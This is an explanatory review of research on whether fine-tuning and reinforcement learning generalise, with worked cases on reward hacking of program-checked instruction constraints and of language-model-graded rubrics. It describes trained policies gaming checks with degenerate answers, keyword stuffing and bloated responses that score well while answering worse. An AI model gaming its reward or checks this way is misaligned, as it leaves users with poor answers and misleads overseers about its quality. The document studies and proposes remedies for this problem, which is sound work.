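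Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that Chu and colleagues fine-tuned without long worked reasoning. Ren's team fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with such reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had gained little in some other subjects and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming tasks. A model trained on the same examples without the long reasoning reached only 48.3% and 40.3%.

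Someone testing early could therefore have mistaken a temporary dip for a lasting failure to generalise. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, success under the new rule tended to rise early and collapse later. Since success under the new rule can rise or fall as training continues, a developer should measure it at several points.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave fine-tuning too little data. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight responses to each problem, while ordinary fine-tuning used one correct response. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning did about as well when it used the same number of responses, roughly 138,000, including incorrect ones. It did better with a suitable mixture of sources.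 But 90% of the best mixture came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning alone could have found those solutions.

In one of their results, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, after being fine-tuned on another model's solutions. This probably doesn't reflect lost ability, because random guessing would give at least about 10%. The scoring program probably failed to find an answer in most responses.

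Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent in one of five environments, including a web shop and a simulated household, and tested it in all five. On average, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 51 points in the environment it had trained in and 3 points in the others. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 and 3 points respectively. Transfer was weaker where the available actions, the observations or the necessary background knowledge differed. The tasks also changed between environments, so memorised commands may account for only part of the gap.

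*Witness* (2026) tests unfamiliar rules more cleanly. It trained two models on 22 puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, used eight other games to choose checkpoints, and ran the final test on 17 more. The larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved on games with rules absent from training. Qwen3.5-9B did not improve even on its training reward, so its result is little evidence about whether a learned skill would have transferred.

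Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning strengthens only what the policy already does successfully. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models from scratch on games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. The prompt doesn't mention the change, so the model has to infer it from the key's failures.

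Before reinforcement learning, the models gave the other tool a probability of 56% after two failures with a reliable type of lock. Reinforcement learning raised this to 77%, closer to the best strategy. But when the original games showed switching tools in at most one in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning made switching even less likely. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

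Chu and colleagues' navigation training never included relative directions, so it could not reward the model for using them. The model had to keep whatever ability it already had for reading a new list of moves. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) suggests why reinforcement learning might preserve this ability better. It found that reinforcement learning largely preserves a model's internal representations, while supervised fine-tuning quickly adds specialised ones. But the model must still have the ability when reinforcement learning begins. When Chu and colleagues started from a heavily fine-tuned navigation model that got less than 1% of steps right under the new rule, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance.

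## Worked case: instructions checked by short programs

When a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in under 100 words, a simple program can check the word count but not whether the text is a recipe. Developers use such programs as rewards when they train models to follow instructions. They can then test a model on the kinds of constraint used in training, on unfamiliar constraints, or on whether its responses do what the user wanted. In several recent experiments, scores rose on both familiar and unfamiliar constraints while the answers got worse.

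### How IFEval checks a response

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that together cover 25 types of constraint. A prompt might set a minimum number of words, require a keyword three times, forbid commas or ask for a title in double angle brackets. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) counts 305 prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three.

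One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. A program checks the limit by counting the words, so it would accept the builder's name, a wrong name or an unrelated word. Because the program returns a pass or a fail, a developer can also use the result as a reward, giving points for each constraint that a response satisfies.

The programs can also reject good responses. If a prompt requires the closing line "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model prints it in bold, the asterisks used for bolding break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which removes the asterisks, the first line and the last line in every combination and accepts the response if any version passes. This can accept a response that is too long, because removing a line shortens it. The score also depends on whether a response must satisfy all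 of a prompt's constraints or gets credit for each one. In 2023 the same GPT-4 responses scored from 76.9% to 85.4%, depending on these choices.

### Training on some constraints and testing on others

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced 58 new types of constraint to test whether models had learned more than these 25. Its benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts, most of which combine a request from a real chatbot conversation with one or two of the new constraints. For instance, the model may have to put every fifth word in French or write two statements for every question.

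The researchers wrote another 29 types of constraint for training, called IFTrain. They then used GRPO to train several models on prompts with constraints from both IFTrain and IFEval. One of these models was Tulu-DPO, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model before its own reinforcement learning. The table also gives its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses to ordinary requests.

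| Test | Tulu-DPO before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 |

Training included IFEval's constraint types, so the 11.1-point gain on IFEval was measured with the same rules on held-out prompts. IFBench uses rules held out from training, and the score there rose by 19.1 points, about five times the standard error of the gain. The policy must therefore have learned something that works beyond the constraints it trained on.

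These figures compare the trained model with the model it started from. The paper's introduction instead gives a rise on IFBench from 28.9 to 45.9. The 28.9 is the score of the finished Tulu 3, and the paper's results list 45.9 for a Qwen model. The two comparisons differ little here, but only the first measures the effect of this training.

Some of the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench closely resemble constraints in IFTrain. Both sets include a constraint that requires a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, in almost the same words. IFTrain requires one palindrome, while IFBench requires ten. IFTrain forbids using any word twice, and IFBench limits how often each word may appear. The gain on IFBench therefore probably reflects both transfer to new kinds of constraint and practice on similar ones.

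Another experiment kept the constraint types and changed only the numbers in them. When the constraint was a maximum number of sentences, training used limits between 20 and 40, and the test used limits between 1 and 20. Policies trained on separate ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than policies trained on the test's range. A policy that always wrote 15 sentences would satisfy every limit in training but fail when the test allowed only five. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked about as well as training on the test's range, and often better.

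Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the number of constraint types. Every run used all 29 IFTrain types, plus between 5 and 25 from IFEval. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but the number of IFEval types made less difference on IFBench. Training on more of the tested types therefore mainly improved scores on those types. Leaving out whole categories showed how much the types depend on one another. IFEval scores fell the most without length or keyword constraints and barely changed without constraints on capital letters.

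Policies did better on both benchmarks after training with up to five or six constraints per prompt, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

### Constraints without an answer

The AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third while both constraint scores rose. AlpacaEval's prompts are ordinary requests without IFBench's artificial constraints, so the need to obey such constraints can't explain the fall. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 84.3% to 83.2%, which suggests the policy had not become much worse at everything.

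IFBench could not reveal this problem because its programs, like IFEval's, don't check whether a response answers the request. A response can pass both with the required words and nothing else. Pyatkin and colleagues print one response to a word problem about the best price for potted flowers. The prompt also required the word "interview" five times, four other keywords and at least 972 words. The response repeats the keywords in bold over and over without working out a price.

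The three evaluations therefore support different conclusions:

| Evaluation | What it shares with the training reward | What a gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Constraint types and checking by program | The policy satisfies familiar constraints on new prompts |
| IFBench | Checking by program | The policy also satisfies constraints it has not practised |
| Rating of the answer | Neither | The policy gives better answers to requests |

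Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate IFEval and IFBench responses after removing the constraints from the prompts. It rated the model's responses from before training higher than those from after. The researchers then added a reward model to the training. A response that satisfied a constraint gained a point if the reward model scored it highly and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30, 4.5 points above the starting model's. Much of the earlier gain may have come from responses that the reward model would have scored poorly, although the two runs also differed in their training settings.

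### From held-out test to public ranking

When IFBench appeared in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, added it to its Intelligence Index that year. In May 2026 Ai2, which built the benchmark, reported that scores had not saturated, partly because most developers were not focusing their training on complex instructions. The leading models Ai2 listed scored between 54.3% and 82.9%.

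Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index because the benchmark no longer separated frontier models well enough. The company still runs it separately, and its *IFBench Benchmark* lists a top score of 83.3%, barely higher than in May. The checking programs are public, so anyone can train on the 58 types or choose a model by its IFBench score. IFBench tests a new model on unfamiliar constraints only if the developer did neither.

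A model can also score high on the checks while answering the request poorly. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate from 1 to 10 how well frontier models' IFBench responses answered the request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings. When the researchers removed the constraints from the prompts, every model they compared got high ratings, so the models were able to answer the requests.

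In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. It wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check and got a rating of 2.00. Its answer to the same request without the constraint got 9.33.

Comparing models from different developers can't show what caused such responses. Yoon and colleagues therefore looked at OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. But OLMo 3's reinforcement learning included other tasks, so the constraint reward might not be the cause.

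In a more direct test, the researchers trained models on constraints alone in five set-ups: Tulu-DPO, and two Qwen3 models each with and without a written reasoning phase. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, with a drop in every set-up. Constraints on individual words, where the starting models were weakest, brought the largest gains in satisfaction and the largest losses in quality. For example, when asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, one trained model answered only "config".

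### Rewarding responses that fit the request

The researchers' repair is Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, or CALIF. It starts from the probability that an ideal policy would give to a response *y*, given a request *x* and its constraints *c*. Bayes' rule splits this probability into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x,c) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(c \mid x,y)$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". It leaves out a divisor that is the same for every response and so can't affect which one is best. In logarithms, the best response maximises

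$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(c \mid x,y)$$

The checking programs stand in for *p*(*c* | *x*,*y*), which is high when the response satisfies the constraints. The ordinary reward does not represent *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the response given the request alone. For example, "Config" satisfies the constraint on repeated words but is an unlikely reply to someone who wants an explanation.

A frozen copy of the starting policy can estimate the missing term. Given the request without the constraints, it assigns a probability to each token of the response. CALIF uses the average logarithm of these probabilities, ℓ. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, ℓ averaged −1.50 before training, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 22%. After training on constraints alone, it fell to −5.91, or about 0.3%.

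The researchers tried to remedy this by adding a bonus that grows with ℓ. ℓ rose to −0.68, but quality fell to 1.91 and the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The policy had learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict and so raises the average probability without adding to the answer. The term in Bayes' rule is the sum of the logarithms, but each extra token lowers that sum, so rewarding it would favour very short responses.

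CALIF therefore rewards values of ℓ only within a range. Before training, the starting policy answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. The frozen copy then scores both responses as answers to the request alone. The constrained response gives the lower limit, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained one gives the upper limit, ℓ₁. If *v* is the share of constraints that a new response satisfies, its reward depends on ℓ as follows:

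- Below ℓ₀, the reward is *v*. The response gets credit for its constraints but no bonus, because it fits the request less well than the starting policy's own attempt.
- From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁, the reward is *v* + 0.1, provided that *v* is above zero.
- Above ℓ₁, the reward is zero, because the response is more predictable than a natural answer and may be repetitive.

If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, the response receives *v* up to ℓ₁ and nothing above it. When every response in a GRPO group satisfies all its constraints, the bonus can determine which ones training reinforces, even though it looks small.

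The table shows what each part contributes for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality (1–10) | Average ℓ | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints alone | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints plus direct bonus for ℓ | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
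| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The policy again writes very short responses without the lower limit. Removing the upper limit makes its responses longer and more predictable, and their quality falls. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model could also preserve quality, but with almost no gain in constraint satisfaction, which was 23.00% at the strength where quality stayed at 3.98.

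Across the five set-ups, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and quality slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. Training on constraints alone raised constraint satisfaction by more than twice as much, so a developer who looked only at IFBench would choose it even though it produced worse answers.

Yoon and colleagues also tested the policies on three benchmarks with written criteria for both content and constraints: AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. These give nine measures, or 45 comparisons across the five set-ups. CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of them, and training on constraints alone beat it in 14. The 45 results are not independent, because several measures are based on the same responses.

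Six of the 14 successes came from one set-up, Qwen3-4B with reasoning, which improved on most measures even when only constraints earned a reward. Three of the other eight were in ComplexBench's format score, the measure most similar to the training constraints. But ComplexBench's score for useful and factual answers fell in all five set-ups. CALIF kept that score within one point of its starting value in every set-up, so it mainly prevented a loss of usefulness.

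### How far to trust the quality ratings

The judges rated each response as an answer to the request without its constraints. A policy can therefore lose points for obeying the user, since French words or a row of emoji look odd when the constraint isn't shown. Three of IFBench's 58 constraint types require the model to copy text or ignore the request. If these types are as common as the others, they could account for only about half a point of the 1.55-point fall in the average rating, even if every response to them fell from 10 to 1.

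A better check is to look only at prompts where the model satisfied the constraints both before and after training, because a drop in quality there can't come from newly obeying them. On these prompts, quality still fell by 1.26 points on average after training on constraints alone, and it stayed the same with CALIF. On prompts where the model satisfied the constraints only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points with the constraint-only reward and 0.28 with CALIF. The two methods succeeded on different prompts, so the last two figures are not perfectly comparable.

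Length alone doesn't explain the ratings. Judges may also prefer long answers, and training on constraints made responses much shorter, but the policy with the direct likelihood bonus wrote the longest responses in the table and got the lowest rating.

Most of the ratings came from a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also judged direct comparisons between CALIF and ordinary training, and CALIF won 78.10% of them, counting each tie as half a win. The researchers showed it each pair of responses in both orders, which guards against a preference for whichever comes first. This check would not reveal a preference that affects both the ratings and the comparisons.

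Human labels give some idea of how reliable such judges are. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) compared another model, Gemma-4-31b, with human annotators on whether documents met their requirements. The model reached an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The judge and task were different, but this imperfect agreement is a reason to put more weight on a fall of 1.55 points than on CALIF's rise of 0.08.

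The ratings also become less informative once a judge supplies the reward. Yoon and colleagues trained Tulu-DPO with a bonus for responses that a Qwen judge rated highly. GPT-5.6 Sol, using the Qwen judge's instructions, later rated the resulting policy 5.43 for quality and CALIF 5.23. But on AdvancedIF, 28.9% of the policy's responses met every criterion, compared with 32.9% for CALIF.

Short programs can check for particular tricks without judging a response's overall quality. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) wrote trap prompts and programs that detect tricks such as printing the placeholder "<<title>>" where the user wanted a real title. They kept these "trip wires" out of the reward. When they required a language model to confirm during training that each response served the user's intent, the share of trap prompts on which the policy was caught using a trick fell from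 14.53% to 7.60%. Such programs take little compute and are easy to interpret, but they miss tricks that nobody has listed.

### Mixed evidence on transfer

Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern with different software and another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training on IFTrain raised the model's IFBench score from 27.0% to 43.0%, but its AdvancedIF score fell from 39.2% to 37.4% and its ComplexBench score from 32.4% to 31.6%. Both drops are small enough that chance could explain them. The median response length fell more clearly, from 114 words to 28.5.

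Their alternative reward, LIFT-Train, also checks whether each section of a document contains the requested content, which prevented the responses from collapsing in this way. Nearly all of the measured improvement was on the researchers' own benchmark, which uses the same scoring function as the reward. The score there rose from 42.3% to 82.2%, while the gains on the four other benchmarks were between 0.3 and 1.1 points.

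Training on checkable constraints can also coincide with broader gains. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a stage of instruction-following training raised IFEval from 90.5% to 94.5%, IFBench from 63.8% to 77.8% and AdvancedIF from 45.5% to 62.9%. This stage also targeted instructions that carry over from one message to the next, which AdvancedIF tests, so the checks by programs may not account for all of the improvement.

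Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, combined programs with a language model in the reward. The programs checked length, format and keywords, while the language model checked requirements such as style and content. The researchers trained two models on about 22,000 instructions. Both improved greatly on IFEval, but only one improved on AlpacaEval:

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after |
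|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 68.4 | 84.5 | 7.9 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.9 | 75.6 | 16.6 | 15.5 |

The Tulu model had not yet learned from preferences between responses, a step that greatly raised AlpacaEval scores in Pyatkin and colleagues' tests, so it had plenty of room to improve. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge, and part of the rise could come from preferences that this judge shares with the language model used in the reward.

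Removing the language model from the reward tests the programs more directly. Trained with programs alone, the Tulu model still rose from 68.4% to 74.7% on IFEval. On CFBench, a Chinese benchmark with a wider range of requirements, it fell from 63% to 59%, whereas the combined reward raised it to 72%. The fall could partly be chance, but the 13-point gap between the two rewards is much too large to be chance. About 78% of the constraints in the training data needed the language model's judgement, so the policy trained with programs alone received no reward for satisfying most of the constraints in its prompts.

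## Worked case: rubrics graded by a language model

Short programs can't check whether medical advice is sound or an explanation makes sense. For such tasks, developers often use a checklist for each prompt, called a *rubric*, and have a language model decide which items a response satisfies. The training rule consists of both the rubric and the grader, and a policy can exploit faults in either.

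### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion *k* in a rubric has a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*. The grader's verdict *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward, as Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, write it, is the weighted average of these verdicts:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The rubric might give five points for saying that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care, three for asking the baby's age and two for recommending fluids. A response that asks the age and recommends fluids gets five of the ten points, so its reward is 0.5.

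A careless grader might also award the five points for urgent care to a response that only says "see a doctor if you are worried". A more careful grader with the same rubric would expose this mistake. But the rubric has no criterion for doses, so even a perfect grader wouldn't deduct points from a response that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. Changing the grader can't reveal this gap, but a judge who reads the whole answer without the rubric can.

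Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made both comparisons on the same policies.

### Changing the grader

The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions and rubrics from a collection called RubricHub. They used 12,519 medical questions for training and 1,391 for testing, and 19,806 science questions for training and 2,201 for testing. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another, with all other settings the same. A panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the responses with the same rubrics and grading instructions, and the panel's grades were never used as a reward.

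Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded responses to 300 test questions per subject. They looked at the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

*N<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the grader newly credits criterion *k*, *J<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and the sums run over the criteria of all test questions. For example, suppose the grader newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. If the panel unanimously rejects the criterion with weight 3 and one of those with weight 1, the rate is 4/10, or 40%. If one panel member had accepted the criterion with weight 3, the rate would be 10%.

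The table also shows how often each grader agreed with the panel's majority on responses from the untrained policy.

| Subject | Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
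| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate leaves out criteria that the policy already satisfied, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the reward was undeserved. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved at first. The panel's reward for it rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. The reward from GPT-4o-mini was highest at or near the end of training.

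The rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than the rate's level, because a panel that was simply stricter than the grader would reject some new credit from the start. *Rubric Dropout*, which compared GPT-4o-mini with a single stronger judge, makes a similar argument about scores. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its curve by a constant, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. This argument doesn't cover a judge whose errors change as the policy changes.

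Another weakness of the exploitation rate is that it counts a criterion as new again if the criterion loses credit and then regains it. Late in training, when the policy has less left to learn, such borderline cases may make up more of the new credit. This effect probably can't explain the whole rise, since the runs with GPT-OSS-120B showed no such trend.

Larger policies didn't solve the problem. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these models higher rewards, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

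Across the four main runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases of wrongly credited criteria and had language models sort them by the grader's mistake. In 36.0%, the grader credited a criterion with several requirements when the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, it credited something that the response only implied or didn't state. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related topic or idea instead of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were almost the same.

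As an outside check, the researchers tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, and graded the responses with GPT-4.1. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but its published scores give about 19%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader reached 31.9% at step 350 and still scored 31.6% at step 450. These results confirm that the better grader produced the better policy, but HealthBench, like the training, scores responses with rubrics.

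### A warning sign from the policy itself

Having three frontier models grade every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. The policy writes ten responses to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in the prompt and without it. If ℓ<sub>with</sub> and ℓ<sub>without</sub> are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is

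$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}})$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric in view. If a typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, Δ is about −0.22. A value closer to zero means the policy writes much the same way with or without the rubric.

In each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97, and the step where the gap was closest to zero was within 100 steps of the one where the panel's reward peaked. With GPT-4o-mini as grader, both steps came well before the end of training, so a developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the best point instead of where training reward was highest would have raised the panel's reward by less than two points.

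The researchers checked that the responses written with the rubric stayed good during training, and found that the panel gave even the untrained medical model 0.75 when the rubric was in its input. Without the rubric, no checkpoint of the run with GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.38. The model could therefore satisfy most of the criteria from the start, but only when it was given them.

The gap measures only how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble those it writes for the rubric. If the rubric leaves out something important, the gap can keep closing while the answers get worse.

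### Dropping the rubric

The second comparison used the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader. The panel compared its responses with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On 432 prompts, majority vote produced a clear winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these, the majority preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they did not.

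The judges who didn't see the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges still had instructions about what to value. Their prompt asked for all the ratings in the table and instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counted errors, so a longer answer could get a lower rating than a shorter one with the same share of wrong claims. Judges with different instructions might have penalized the trained model's long answers less.

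The reversal was weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. In science, the policy trained with the stronger grader also came closer to its starting point, but still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the medical comparison with newer Qwen models and three training runs per method. Two judges given no rubric preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of medical comparisons, but both preferred the trained model in dialogue and creative writing. Training on rubrics can therefore improve answers in some areas and make them worse in others.

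### Points for what a response includes

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on what a response includes. A rubric writer can easily list the facts that should appear in an answer, but not every way the answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

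During training, satisfaction of the inclusion criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting more inclusion criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01), which suggests that longer answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

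All these changes happened during the same training, and quantities that change steadily over time tend to correlate even if neither causes the other. To show that the rubric's balance caused the decline, researchers would have to change only that balance.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, came close to doing this with the same starting model and the same medical collection. They split each response into units of about one sentence and counted a unit only if it was both necessary and correct. The share of such units is the response's precision *P*, and the ordinary rubric score is its recall *C*. Their reward combines the two:

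$$R = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

A β above 1 gives more weight to the rubric score, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. A response can't earn a high reward if either *P* or *C* is very low.

The model trained with the ordinary rubric reward won only 10.6% of comparisons with the untrained model, while the one trained with the combined reward won 68.0% and covered the rubric about as well. This is much stronger evidence that missing penalties contributed to the decline. But the judge followed Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions to assess correctness and conciseness, and the combined reward had trained the model on very similar qualities, so the judge was less independent of the reward than in the original comparison. Ryu and colleagues report that the preference for their model held with other judge instructions.

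*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the way the reward adds up the criteria. In the fever example above, a response gets half the points without mentioning urgent care. Something similar happened in one of the paper's medical tests, where a parent writes only "My baby has a fever". The policy trained on an ordinary rubric replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that a referral not be buried in the text.

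Across the medical tests, this training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric coverage from 26.6% to 32.1%, but its score on physicians' criteria that training had not used fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. The researchers grouped the training criteria, without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only when a response met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Their full method also withholds a group's credit for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. With this method, the model scored 36.8% on the physicians' criteria, still far below its 54.1% before the training.

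The two explanations are compatible, since a policy can collect easy points and also add material that no criterion penalizes.

### Testing with the grader used in training

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) evaluated their model mainly with the same rule they used to train it. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, they used GPT-OSS-120B to write about 100,000 questions and rubrics from scientific and technical documents. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 70% of the questions, with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. They gave the source passage to the grader but not to the model being trained.

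On held-out questions, the score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, but GPT-OSS-20B graded those answers too. The researchers also chose the checkpoint by its held-out rubric score. The policy could therefore have learned to exploit the grader, as the researchers acknowledge, or the rubrics.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on about 90% of criteria, so grader error may be a smaller worry than gaps in the rubrics. Those gaps are untested because nobody compared the answers without using the rubrics.

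Bhattarai and colleagues also report results on four benchmarks that were not used in the reward. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH. On GPQA Main, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 25.2% to 33.9%, and on the harder Diamond set from 24.2% to 32.3%. GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained model did no better than guessing. The GPQA gains might reflect better scientific reasoning, or the model might have become better at answering in the required form. Either way, the gains on the four benchmarks are better evidence of broader improvement than the 45.6-point rise in the rubric score, even though they are much smaller and come from a single training run.

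### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which mistakes a grader makes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a test bed in which they plant one known bias at a time. One language model scores the response as usual, and another checks for a particular feature, which earns a bonus of 0.5. The researchers train the policy on the total and keep the score without the bonus as a second measure.

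The researchers planted preferences for certain words, a particular format, phrases that bless the reader, and self-praise. They tested each with Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and medical tasks from HealthBench. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The researchers counted hacking as having started once the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

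The table also uses odds ratios to show how strongly each feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in others, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common.

| Planted preference | Tasks | Odds ratio before hacking | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
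| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |

Hacking generally began earlier when good answers already contained the feature, perhaps because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers. Six cases are too few to establish a rule. The policy never exploited blessings on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, so a grader can have a bias that does no visible harm within a given amount of training.

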